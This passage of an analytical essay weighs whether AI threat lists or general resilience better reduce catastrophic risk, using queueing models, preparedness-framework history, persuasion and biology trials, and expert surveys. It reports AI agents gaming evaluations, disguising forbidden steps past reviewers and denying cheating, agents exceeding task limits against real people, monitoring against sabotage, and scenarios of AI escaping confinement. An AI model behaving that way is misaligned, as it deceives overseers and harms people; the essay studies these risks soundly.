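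Safety from fire also depends on wealth. The World Health Organization attributes about 180,000 deaths a year to burns, nearly all of them in low- and middle-income countries. In Zaremba's account, fire became safe long ago, but many people still lack the layers of protection he describes.

### If ignored warnings outnumber surprises

Seven hazards in the table did large harm after somebody had described them, and two did so before anyone had described them. The selection is too small and skewed to make that ratio reliable, but the cases in the European Environment Agency's two volumes mostly fit the same pattern. If AI follows it too, a longer threat list would prevent less harm than a faster response to the threats already listed. A faster response would require paying independent researchers to watch for early signs of harm and giving somebody the authority to act before the proof is complete,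 as Kelsey had.

This weakens premise 1 but does not refute the case for general resilience. Spare hospital beds help people whether the government was surprised or ignored warnings, so an advocate of resilience can argue from neglect rather than surprise. But the same neglect would probably affect resilience, since a government that leaves its asbestos rules unenforced for nearly four decades is unlikely to diligently maintain stockpiles for unnamed emergencies.

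The frequency of unforeseen harms is also a poor measure of their importance. Nuclear winter and ozone loss could have harmed almost everyone on Earth, and nobody clearly warned of either until the technology behind it had been in use for about four decades. A few surprises of that size could outweigh many neglected warnings about smaller harms, so this history weakens premise 2 less than it weakens premise 1.

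The European Environment Agency also suggests that regulators prepare for unknown hazards by looking for properties that would make any harm worse. A chemical that stays in the air for a century, as some CFCs do, deserves suspicion before anyone knows its effects, because nobody can remove it. The agency also recommends avoiding technological "monopolies" such as asbestos and CFCs, so that people have alternatives if a product turns out to be dangerous. In AI, the closest equivalent to a long-lived chemical may be a model whose weights anyone can download, since its developer can't recall it as OpenAI recalled its sycophantic update. A few models that run most of an economy's software would be the equivalent of a monopoly. A regulator could check for both properties today without predicting any particular disaster.

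## Whether safeguards can keep pace with new hazards

Britain took 33 years to turn Lucy Deane's warning about asbestos dust into rules for factories. Premise 3 is that safeguards against AI hazards will lag in a similar way. Most people would agree that safeguards tend to come late, but it is harder to say how late they can come before the delay is dangerous. Queueing theory helps answer that.

### How many hazards stand uncovered

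Suppose new hazards appear at a rate of λ a year, and people take τ years on average to recognise each one and cover it with a working safeguard. In the long run, the average number of uncovered hazards is λ × τ. This is Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. If 30 customers an hour enter a bank and each stays for six minutes, the bank holds three customers on average, whether they arrive evenly or in bunches. The law requires only that the averages be stable.

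If four new hazards appear each year and each takes eighteen months to safeguard against, 4 × 1.5 = 6 hazards are uncovered at any time. As with burglary and influenza, there will always be some backlog unless safeguards are instant. Premise 3 matters only if the backlog keeps growing or contains hazards that could do enormous damage.

A backlog can grow quickly when the same few people handle every hazard. For example, a team might be able to cover six hazards a year if it always had work to do. If hazards arrive at random and vary widely in difficulty, each one stays uncovered for an average of 1 / (6 − λ) years, where λ is the number that arrive per year. At four arrivals a year, the average wait is six months, with an average of two hazards uncovered. At five, the wait is a year, with five uncovered, and at 5.5 it is two years, with eleven uncovered. At six or more, the backlog grows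 without limit. A team that seems to be keeping up may therefore fall far behind if arrivals rise slightly.

If one new hazard in twenty could cause a catastrophe, such hazards arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year, and with the original τ of eighteen months, an average of 0.3 are uncovered at any time. If each has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe while it is uncovered, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 a year, or about an 11% chance of at least one in twenty years. If only one new hazard in 200 could cause a catastrophe, the chance is about 1%. If people can identify the worst hazards early, they can deal with those first, which shortens τ where it matters most.

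These figures are invented. Nobody has a good estimate of λ for AI, because the count depends on what qualifies as a new kind of hazard. The delay is easier to study, since developers date their threat lists.

### How long developers take to revise their lists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to search continuously for "unknown unknowns". It made a Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the framework.

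Version 2 came out sixteen months later, in April 2025. OpenAI split model autonomy into three parts and kept only AI self-improvement in the upper tier. It moved nuclear and radiological threats down to the research tier, added sandbagging (a model doing worse on safety tests than it would in real use), and removed persuasion from both tiers.

Another sixteen months later, in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its newer safeguards, but there was still no sign of the rewritten framework.

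If revisions are sixteen months apart, a hazard that arises at a random time between them waits eight months on average for the next revision. In practice, some have waited longer. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, 21 months after OpenAI had listed persuasion. Anthropic gave misaligned AI in high-stakes settings a separate entry in February 2026, sixteen months after its own researchers had published tests for sabotage by AI models. The eighteen months in the example above therefore looks about right as the time for recognition alone, at least for hazards that developers did eventually list. This comparison leaves out the hazards they never listed, which have waited longer. But a company sometimes guards against a hazard before listing it, as Anthropic did with hacking.

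Naming a hazard does not ensure that safeguards against it exist. OpenAI defined a Critical level of hacking ability in its first list of hazards. In the April 2025 version, it had still not specified the safeguards a model at that level would need, and it committed to halting further development until it had. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that its Astra model might have reached that level. By 1 September, it had confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* and set out stronger safeguards. These came almost 33 months after OpenAI first defined the level, but less than a month after it concluded that Astra might have reached it.

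Waiting until a model nears the threshold saves effort if the developer notices in time. But OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. The company has since added detectors that check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses a lot of computing power, about 20% as much as the activity it monitors by OpenAI's estimate. But because the detectors look for unauthorised access, data theft and sabotage in general, one system can catch several kinds of misbehaviour, including some that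 nobody has listed.

It is less clear who maintains the list. The technology site TNW relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Persuasion, listed and then dropped

OpenAI's 2023 list had a four-step scale for persuasion. A "low" model was about as persuasive as a poor-quality article. A "medium" one matched typical human writing or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A "high" one matched someone who could change opinion across a country, and a "critical" one could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" in August 2024.

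Eight months later, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would instead handle it through a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Fortune (2025) reported that the updated framework as a whole divided AI safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer categories.

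In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities published the strongest test of AI persuasion so far, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues). It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, chatted by text for about fourteen minutes with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

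| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it barely helped. The researchers could remove the AI's lead only by limiting it to the length and speed of the debaters' own messages. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. The total number of claims predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly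 could not tell which claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised them by about 7 pence.

These results put current models above "medium" on OpenAI's old scale, since they beat experts as well as ordinary people, but well below "critical". It is unclear whether they reach "high", because a fourteen-minute chat is a poor test of the ability to sway a country.

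The follow-up makes OpenAI's decision look more reasonable. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the same people again, mostly ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. The study also found no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. OpenAI's criteria require harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, and an effect that mostly wears off arguably fails the second test. But a shift in opinion can affect an election if it lasts until polling day, and the study did not test repeated conversations, although most people use chatbots repeatedly.

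My reading of the record would be harsher if nothing had replaced the old entry.

 

OpenAI now covers harmful manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The EU's code explicitly mentions harmful manipulation, so outside rules evidently led the company to cover a hazard it had taken off its own list. OpenAI also changed its Model Spec in October 2026, making "human agency" one of its five core values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, though the company said current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

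In the simple model, a covered hazard stays covered, but the persuasion case shows that cover can be lost. Suppose 40 hazards have safeguards and 5% of them lose their cover each year. Two hazards a year then join the four new ones, so the average backlog rises from 6 to (4 + 2) × 1.5 = 9.

### One drug at a time, or whole classes

Drug regulators have faced the same problem for longer. A chemist can often change a banned molecule slightly and sell a legal drug with similar effects. Britain banned the stimulant mephedrone in April 2010. Sellers turned to naphyrone, a related compound, and the government banned that in July.

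European countries reported 24 new psychoactive substances to the EU's drugs agency in 2009 and 101 in 2014. The number fell to 26 in 2023, then rose to 47 in 2024. By the end of 2024 the agency was monitoring more than 1,000. The EU's older procedure gave member states a year to carry out a ban once it was decided. At the 2014 rate, banning every new substance that way would have left about 100 waiting at that last step alone. New rules cut the deadline to six months in 2018. The EU has formally assessed only a few dozen substances, because most never became common or harmful enough to justify an assessment. The same kind of selection could keep a list of AI hazards manageable.

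Britain's broader Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 2016, bans the supply of almost anything people take for its effect on the mind, except alcohol, caffeine, medicines and a few others. In the model, banning a whole class of substances lowers λ because most new variants are already illegal when they appear.

A Home Office review in 2018 found that more than 300 shops had stopped selling the drugs. Use among people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales fell from 2.6% to 1.2% within a year. But street dealers took over much of the trade, and use persisted among prisoners and homeless people. Deaths involving these drugs in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018. The fall in new substances is also hard to credit to the Act, because the number fell across Europe and the drugs agency thought controls in China had probably contributed.

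Bans on narrower classes have also shifted the problem to other drugs. China banned all fentanyl-type opioids in May 2019. Six of the seven new synthetic opioids that European countries reported in 2023 were nitazenes, which belong to a different chemical family. Britain's National Crime Agency linked nitazenes to at least 400 deaths between June 2023 and January 2025, even though the 2016 Act had already made it illegal to supply them.

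Broad rules also have gaps. Two prosecutions over nitrous oxide collapsed in 2017 because the gas counted as a medicine, which the Act exempts. The government banned it by name in 2023.

This record suggests that a safeguard covering a whole class can close the easiest routes to harm, but determined people find others. It is a fairly good guide to the misuse of AI, where users probe for gaps much as drug makers do. It is less useful for understanding accidents, which nobody is trying to cause. Also, none of these drugs threatened a catastrophe on any of the scales used for AI.

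### Automated researchers and the time to a fix

AI may also shorten the delay. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to correct ten known faults in language models, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. All three were affiliated with Anthropic, its fellowship programme or Berkeley, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

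For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the model to a separate evaluator. The score combined three to five public tests so that a method scored zero unless it improved on all of them. The evaluator rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The researchers withheld one more test from the agents to check that any improvement was real.

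The best methods beat the untreated model on that hidden test for all ten faults, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, the researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

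An improved score often leaves much of the problem unfixed. In two of the sycophancy runs, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The improved model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%.

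The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, they disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer or built training data that imitated the tests. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

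The main limitation for premise 3 is that every fault already had a test, and without one the agents have nothing to optimise. τ includes both the time to recognise a hazard and the time to cover it, and this kind of automation shortens only the second. If the eighteen months in the earlier example consist of twelve to recognise a hazard and six to cover it, cutting the six months to a week reduces the backlog from 6 to about 4.1. If AI also raises the number of new hazards from four to six a year, the backlog returns to about 6.1.

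Some alignment work is also much harder to check than a test score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developer would then count a hazard as covered when it was not, and would probably stop looking for a better safeguard. The fixed tests that Chen and colleagues used avoid much of this problem, but only for faults that someone already knows how to measure.

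Chen and colleagues suggest two ways to recognize faults faster. One is a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test. It might have helped with sycophancy, a known fault for which OpenAI had no release test before its 2025 update. The other is a model trained on the faults of earlier AI systems to predict those of the next. It could help with hazards that resemble past ones, but its training data would contain only faults somebody had noticed.

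## Whether biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks dominate

A backlog of uncovered hazards matters little if those hazards are minor. Premise 2 is that unlisted hazards carry a substantial share of catastrophic risk. In the invented example that introduced the premise, general resilience became the better use of money once that share passed about 17%. Defenders of short lists think the real share is smaller, because they expect biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control to account for nearly all the catastrophic risk from AI.

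### Few ways to kill hundreds of millions

Most disasters kill only people nearby, but a contagious disease can keep spreading. It would take about 270,000 attacks as deadly as those of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, to kill a tenth of humanity. If every patient infects three others, the 21st round of infections would in theory exceed the world's population. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) estimates that the 1918 influenza, which was not designed to be deadly, killed 3–6% of all people.

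Two other mechanisms could plausibly cause harm on this scale. Electricity, water and food distribution could fail together across many countries for months, killing people far from the original fault. Or a capable adversary could keep attacking and adapt to each defence. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are roughly the AI versions of these mechanisms.

Many other harms could kill so many people only through the same few mechanisms. If chatbots inflamed political hatred until two countries went to war, most of the deaths would come from weapons, disease and hunger. A government that had made pathogens hard to obtain and power grids hard to break would therefore have reduced the harm from that war, and from other causes it never considered.

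Defenders of short lists also point to agreement, since the five threat lists compared earlier name much the same hazards.

Focusing on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks leaves out nuclear war, which could also kill billions. The lists that mention nuclear weapons mostly cover the risk of AI helping someone build one. But AI might also make war more likely between states that already have them, for example through bad intelligence like the false report about the Chinese ship. Researchers at RAND described six ways AI could cause the next big war, though they concluded that it probably won't.

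### AI help for laboratory novices

The usual argument about biology starts from the number of people with the skills and access to engineer a pandemic. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number. A few decades ago, only a handful of top scientists could synthesise a virus. AI assistants might raise the number of capable people, and so the risk, by orders of magnitude.

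Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this argument in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work alone on five tasks. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants got equipment, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Half could use the internet without AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions.

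Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI did help people make partial progress. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

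Even the top of that range is far short of orders of magnitude. But so few people finished the core tasks that the main comparison could easily have missed a doubling, and the models tested are now more than a year old. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached its CB-1 threshold, which covers existing kinds of weapons, therefore rests on weaker tests.

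Novices may also be the wrong people to study for judging the worst case. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 30 for engineered ones. Evolution favours diseases that spread, whether or not they kill, while a weapons programme or a murderous cult would try to kill as many people as possible. The trial did not examine how much AI helps a military laboratory.

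### Hacking tests and the step to mass death

The evidence on hacking is stronger. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network simulated by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

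AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a test network, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

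AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services earlier than the designers intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Better tools or a human helper could also have improved the models' results.

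These abilities soon reach models that anyone can download. AISI found that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. If the current gap holds, an open-weight model will match the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, by about April 2027.

The evidence on AI's abilities is strongest for cyberattacks, but it does not show that a cyberattack could kill millions. Of the three risks, cyber has the weakest link between AI's abilities and mass deaths. The NotPetya malware of 2017 cost about $10 billion by a widely cited estimate, yet no single cyberattack appears to have killed even 50 people. Firms can usually restore systems from backups within days or weeks. To kill on a huge scale, an attacker would have to keep essential services down across many countries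 for longer than their stocks of food, fuel and medicine last.

### Whether loss of control is a domain at all

AI systems have now been observed exceeding their instructions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks in July, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI's own agents later went beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people, one of several such incidents across the industry. The largest known so far was the attack on Hugging Face. These incidents are good evidence that AI agents will break rules on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that they could hold out against people trying to stop them.

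It is harder to say what "loss of control" includes because, unlike "biological weapon", the term describes who is causing harm rather than the method. An AI system beyond human control might use a pathogen, a cyberattack, bribery or something nobody has considered.

Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes a RAND study of how AI might cause human extinction, led by the physical scientist Michael Vermeer. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and studied nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. It concluded that detonating all the world's nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors. A combination of engineered pathogens could kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

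The team also found that a few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, far more potent than carbon dioxide, could make the planet uninhabitable. That is less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year. A small team looking for extinction mechanisms found this hazard, and none of the five threat lists includes it, which is a point in favour of premise 2.

A defender of short lists can reply that the gas scenario needs an adversary with enormous power. In Vermeer's account, an AI could cause extinction only if it had that objective, gained control of key physical systems, persuaded people to help it and hide its actions, and could keep operating without humans. Preventing the AI from gaining that power would stop the gas scenario even if nobody had thought of the gas. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* goes further, arguing that the method hardly matters because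 historical genocides needed little technology once the killers controlled a population, and an AI in control would not need to hurry.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point about motives in *The Adolescence of Technology*. An AI might seek power because power helps with almost any task, or it might conclude that it is playing a video game in which the goal is to defeat everyone else. Amodei thinks the concern does not depend on any one such story, because the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability is dangerous.

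Under the safeguard rule, hazards that share a safeguard count as one kind. Before an AI system escapes control, developers can confine it, monitor it and keep the ability to switch it off. These measures work whatever method it would have used to cause harm, so at this stage loss of control is one kind of hazard. After an escape, defenders need a different safeguard for each method, such as vaccines against a pathogen, patches against a worm and inspections of chemical plants against toxic gases. There are then as many kinds of hazard as methods, and nobody can list them all.

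It's fair to count loss of control as a listed risk when the aim is prevention, but misleading to treat its consequences as covered, because an AI that escapes confinement could use any method, including all those not on the list. Focusing on listed risks and building general resilience therefore depend on each other most for this risk.

The loss-of-control category leaves out some AI catastrophes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses earlier work on competitive deployment, organisational failure and interactions among AI systems, and argues that a single "rogue AI" cannot represent all of these mechanisms. Under competitive deployment, people may keep the systems running because their rivals do, so an off switch would help very little.

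### Agreement as evidence

Agreement between lists of the worst hazards is stronger evidence when the lists were written independently. Suppose a careful writer is three times as likely to list a hazard if it is among the worst as if it is not. If five writers list it independently, the odds that it is among the worst rise by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. If four of them copied the first, the odds rise only by a factor of 3.

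There was certainly some copying, since California and the EU built on the companies' frameworks. The theory behind the lists also draws on a fairly small literature. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes two main pathways to extinction, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. It cites five works on these pathways, including books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell that most people who draft such lists have probably read.

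Writers who never read one another could still make the same mistake if they all look for hazards they can measure. A developer can test whether a model writes an exploit, but it is much harder to test whether a thousand firms using the model will make the same error on the same day. OpenAI stated this preference when it made measurability one of its criteria.

Independent evidence for each risk matters more than the number of lists that mention it, and that evidence is much stronger for some risks than for others. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, half a century before ChatGPT, and they had ample experience of epidemics. Hacking also has a long record of losses. The case for loss of control rested mostly on argument until recently, so agreement about it used to be weaker evidence, but incidents at several organisations now support part of the case.

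Agreement among experts can also reflect the limits of what anyone knows at the time. Hardly anyone in 1900 would have listed nuclear weapons among the greatest dangers, yet they destroyed two cities in 1945. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) instead uses the example of biological warfare, which became a real risk even though viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. That example is weaker, because people feared disease and used it as a weapon before they understood its cause. In 1763, more than a century before anyone identified a virus, British officers at Fort Pitt gave Native American envoys blankets from a smallpox hospital, and anyone listing the great killers at the time would have included plague.

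### What researchers thought in 2020

The most direct estimate of the unlisted share comes from August 2020. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey told them to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and asked how likely each of several scenarios was to be the one that had happened. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI:

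- one system that quickly becomes capable of dominating the world
- many systems that developers accidentally train to seek influence
- systems that pursue easily measured goals until people permanently lose some influence over the future

Two of the five scenarios were war and deliberate misuse. The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, but "other scenarios" got the highest median, 20%. Most of the scenarios respondents described under that heading had never appeared in a public write-up.

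Taken at face value, 20% is enough to make general resilience the better investment in the invented example, and the case looks stronger if war also counts as unlisted. But someone with no idea which scenario was most likely might spread 100 points evenly over the six options, giving each about 17%, so answers close to that may reflect ignorance more than judgement. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Respondents also disagreed sharply, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one person. The definition of catastrophe included a future in which humanity survives but makes poor use of AI, which may have added some points to "other".

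The survey shows that almost all of the named scenarios, apart from the one about a single dominant system, had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. This makes it less likely that the list was complete in 2020.

### A larger survey from 2025

A newer and much larger survey gives a different kind of evidence against the dominance of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT repository. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing their peers' reasons. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave one estimate assuming no new safeguards and another assuming companies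 and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts.

| Risk | Without new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The risks closest to biological, cyber and loss-of-control threats rank near the top, but they aren't far ahead. The experts estimated that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These include some that are missing from threat lists, such as inequality and environmental harm. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and misaligned AI together make up less than a quarter of the sum of all 24 percentages.

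These figures need heavy discounting, though. If the risks were independent, the figures would imply at least an 89% chance of one or more such catastrophes within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because one disaster could involve several risks. An AI-designed pathogen, for example, could count under both of the top two risks. Experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, and people often choose a specialism because they already think it important. The survey had no "other" option, so it can show that experts worry about named risks outside the three domains, but it cannot measure unforeseen ones.

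### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 from "other" human-made risks, which include permanent dystopia and nanotechnology. He gave only 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* describes his figures for "other" and unforeseen risks as surprisingly high.

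The separate estimates add up to about 19%, and unforeseen risks make up 18% of that total, almost exactly the break-even point in the invented example. But Ord says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If only the estimate for unforeseen risks is wrong by that much, their share could be from 7% to 39%. So even a reader who trusts Ord cannot tell from his numbers whether premise 2 is true in the sense that matters for spending. His estimate for unforeseen risks also covers every human technology, and he doesn't say how much of it comes from AI.

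Ord expects more surprises because, as he told Wiblin and colleagues, people discovered many of the known existential risks only in the last hundred years, and he saw no particular signs that such discoveries were ending. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that the risk from climate change had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. None of his estimates had changed much, and he did not revisit the unforeseen risks. One change he described was that language models are not inherently agents, so the classic scenario of an AI that seizes control did not directly apply. This part of his review is out of date, because developers have since turned language models into agents, and hundreds of those agents attacked Hugging Face.

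Ord's book appeared five months before the 2020 survey, and many of the people surveyed had probably read it. The two sources are therefore not fully independent, so their similar figures support premise 2 less than they seem to.

### The comparison at each scale

At California's scale, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident, the three domains probably do not dominate. A hazard list that covers hacking would include NotPetya, which was an attack. But in July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update, and one insurer put the direct losses of America's largest companies at over $5 billion. Much of that was lost business, which may not count as property damage under the law. An AI agent with wide access could make a similar mistake. Hospitals, power companies and armies could all have accidents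 of this size, and a threat list would cover only some of them. Premise 2 looks true at this scale, though society would survive each incident and could learn from it.

At a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, the 2025 survey likewise found serious concern about nearly every category. Biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks more plausibly dominate when the threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity. Financial losses no longer count, and a slow harm such as inequality would have to act through war, famine or disease. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments using roughly this threshold produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The survey's figure for weapons and cyberattacks, 21%, is at least 60 times higher, which suggests that much of the concern disappears when the threshold rises.

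Engineered pandemics are the clearest threat at this scale, and a hostile AI is another. Cyberattacks matter less, except as a way to steal a dangerous model or seize control of weapons and factories. Nuclear war is the main threat missing from the short list of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. People have worried about nuclear war for 80 years, so governments could largely fix this omission by adding AI's role in military decisions to their lists. An omission of this kind supports premise 2 only until someone fixes it.

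Human extinction would be very hard to cause. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. Zaire ebolavirus kills about 90% of those it infects, among the highest rates for any disease that spreads between people, so a terrorist with one pathogen would almost certainly leave survivors. Vermeer's team concluded that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident, because someone or something would have to keep working towards extinction after society had collapsed. The dominant risks at this scale are therefore loss of control and people who deliberately use powerful AI to cause extinction. This makes a short list of risks most convincing for extinction, provided that one entry leaves the method open.

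The list grows again if the scale also includes permanent losses that leave people alive, as Ord's definition of existential catastrophe does. Amodei sorts the dangers of powerful AI into five groups, two of which, autonomy and destructive misuse, fit the three domains. The other three are the use of AI to seize power, economic disruption, and "indirect effects", a catch-all for other destabilising changes that follow from very rapid progress. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse cover a wider range in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

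Neither list shows how likely these outcomes are, and some entries are highly speculative. But AI could entrench a dictatorship for centuries even if there were no pandemic or cyberattack and no AI disobeyed its owner. Gradual harms could also add up to a permanent loss. Anyone who counts such futures as catastrophes needs a longer list of risks than someone who counts only deaths.

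## Whether many AI hazards share a few upstream causes

Many AI hazards might share an upstream cause. Removing that cause would reduce even hazards that nobody has identified. Premise 5 is that nobody can do this. The premise is false only if such a cause exists, contributes to a large share of the risk, and can be removed.

### Causes, correlations and labels

Something is an upstream cause of several hazards if removing it, with everything else unchanged, would reduce them all. Two hazards can rise together without either causing the other. Reports of AI-assisted fraud and of chatbot delusions would both tend to increase as more people use chatbots, but catching every fraudster would not prevent any delusions.

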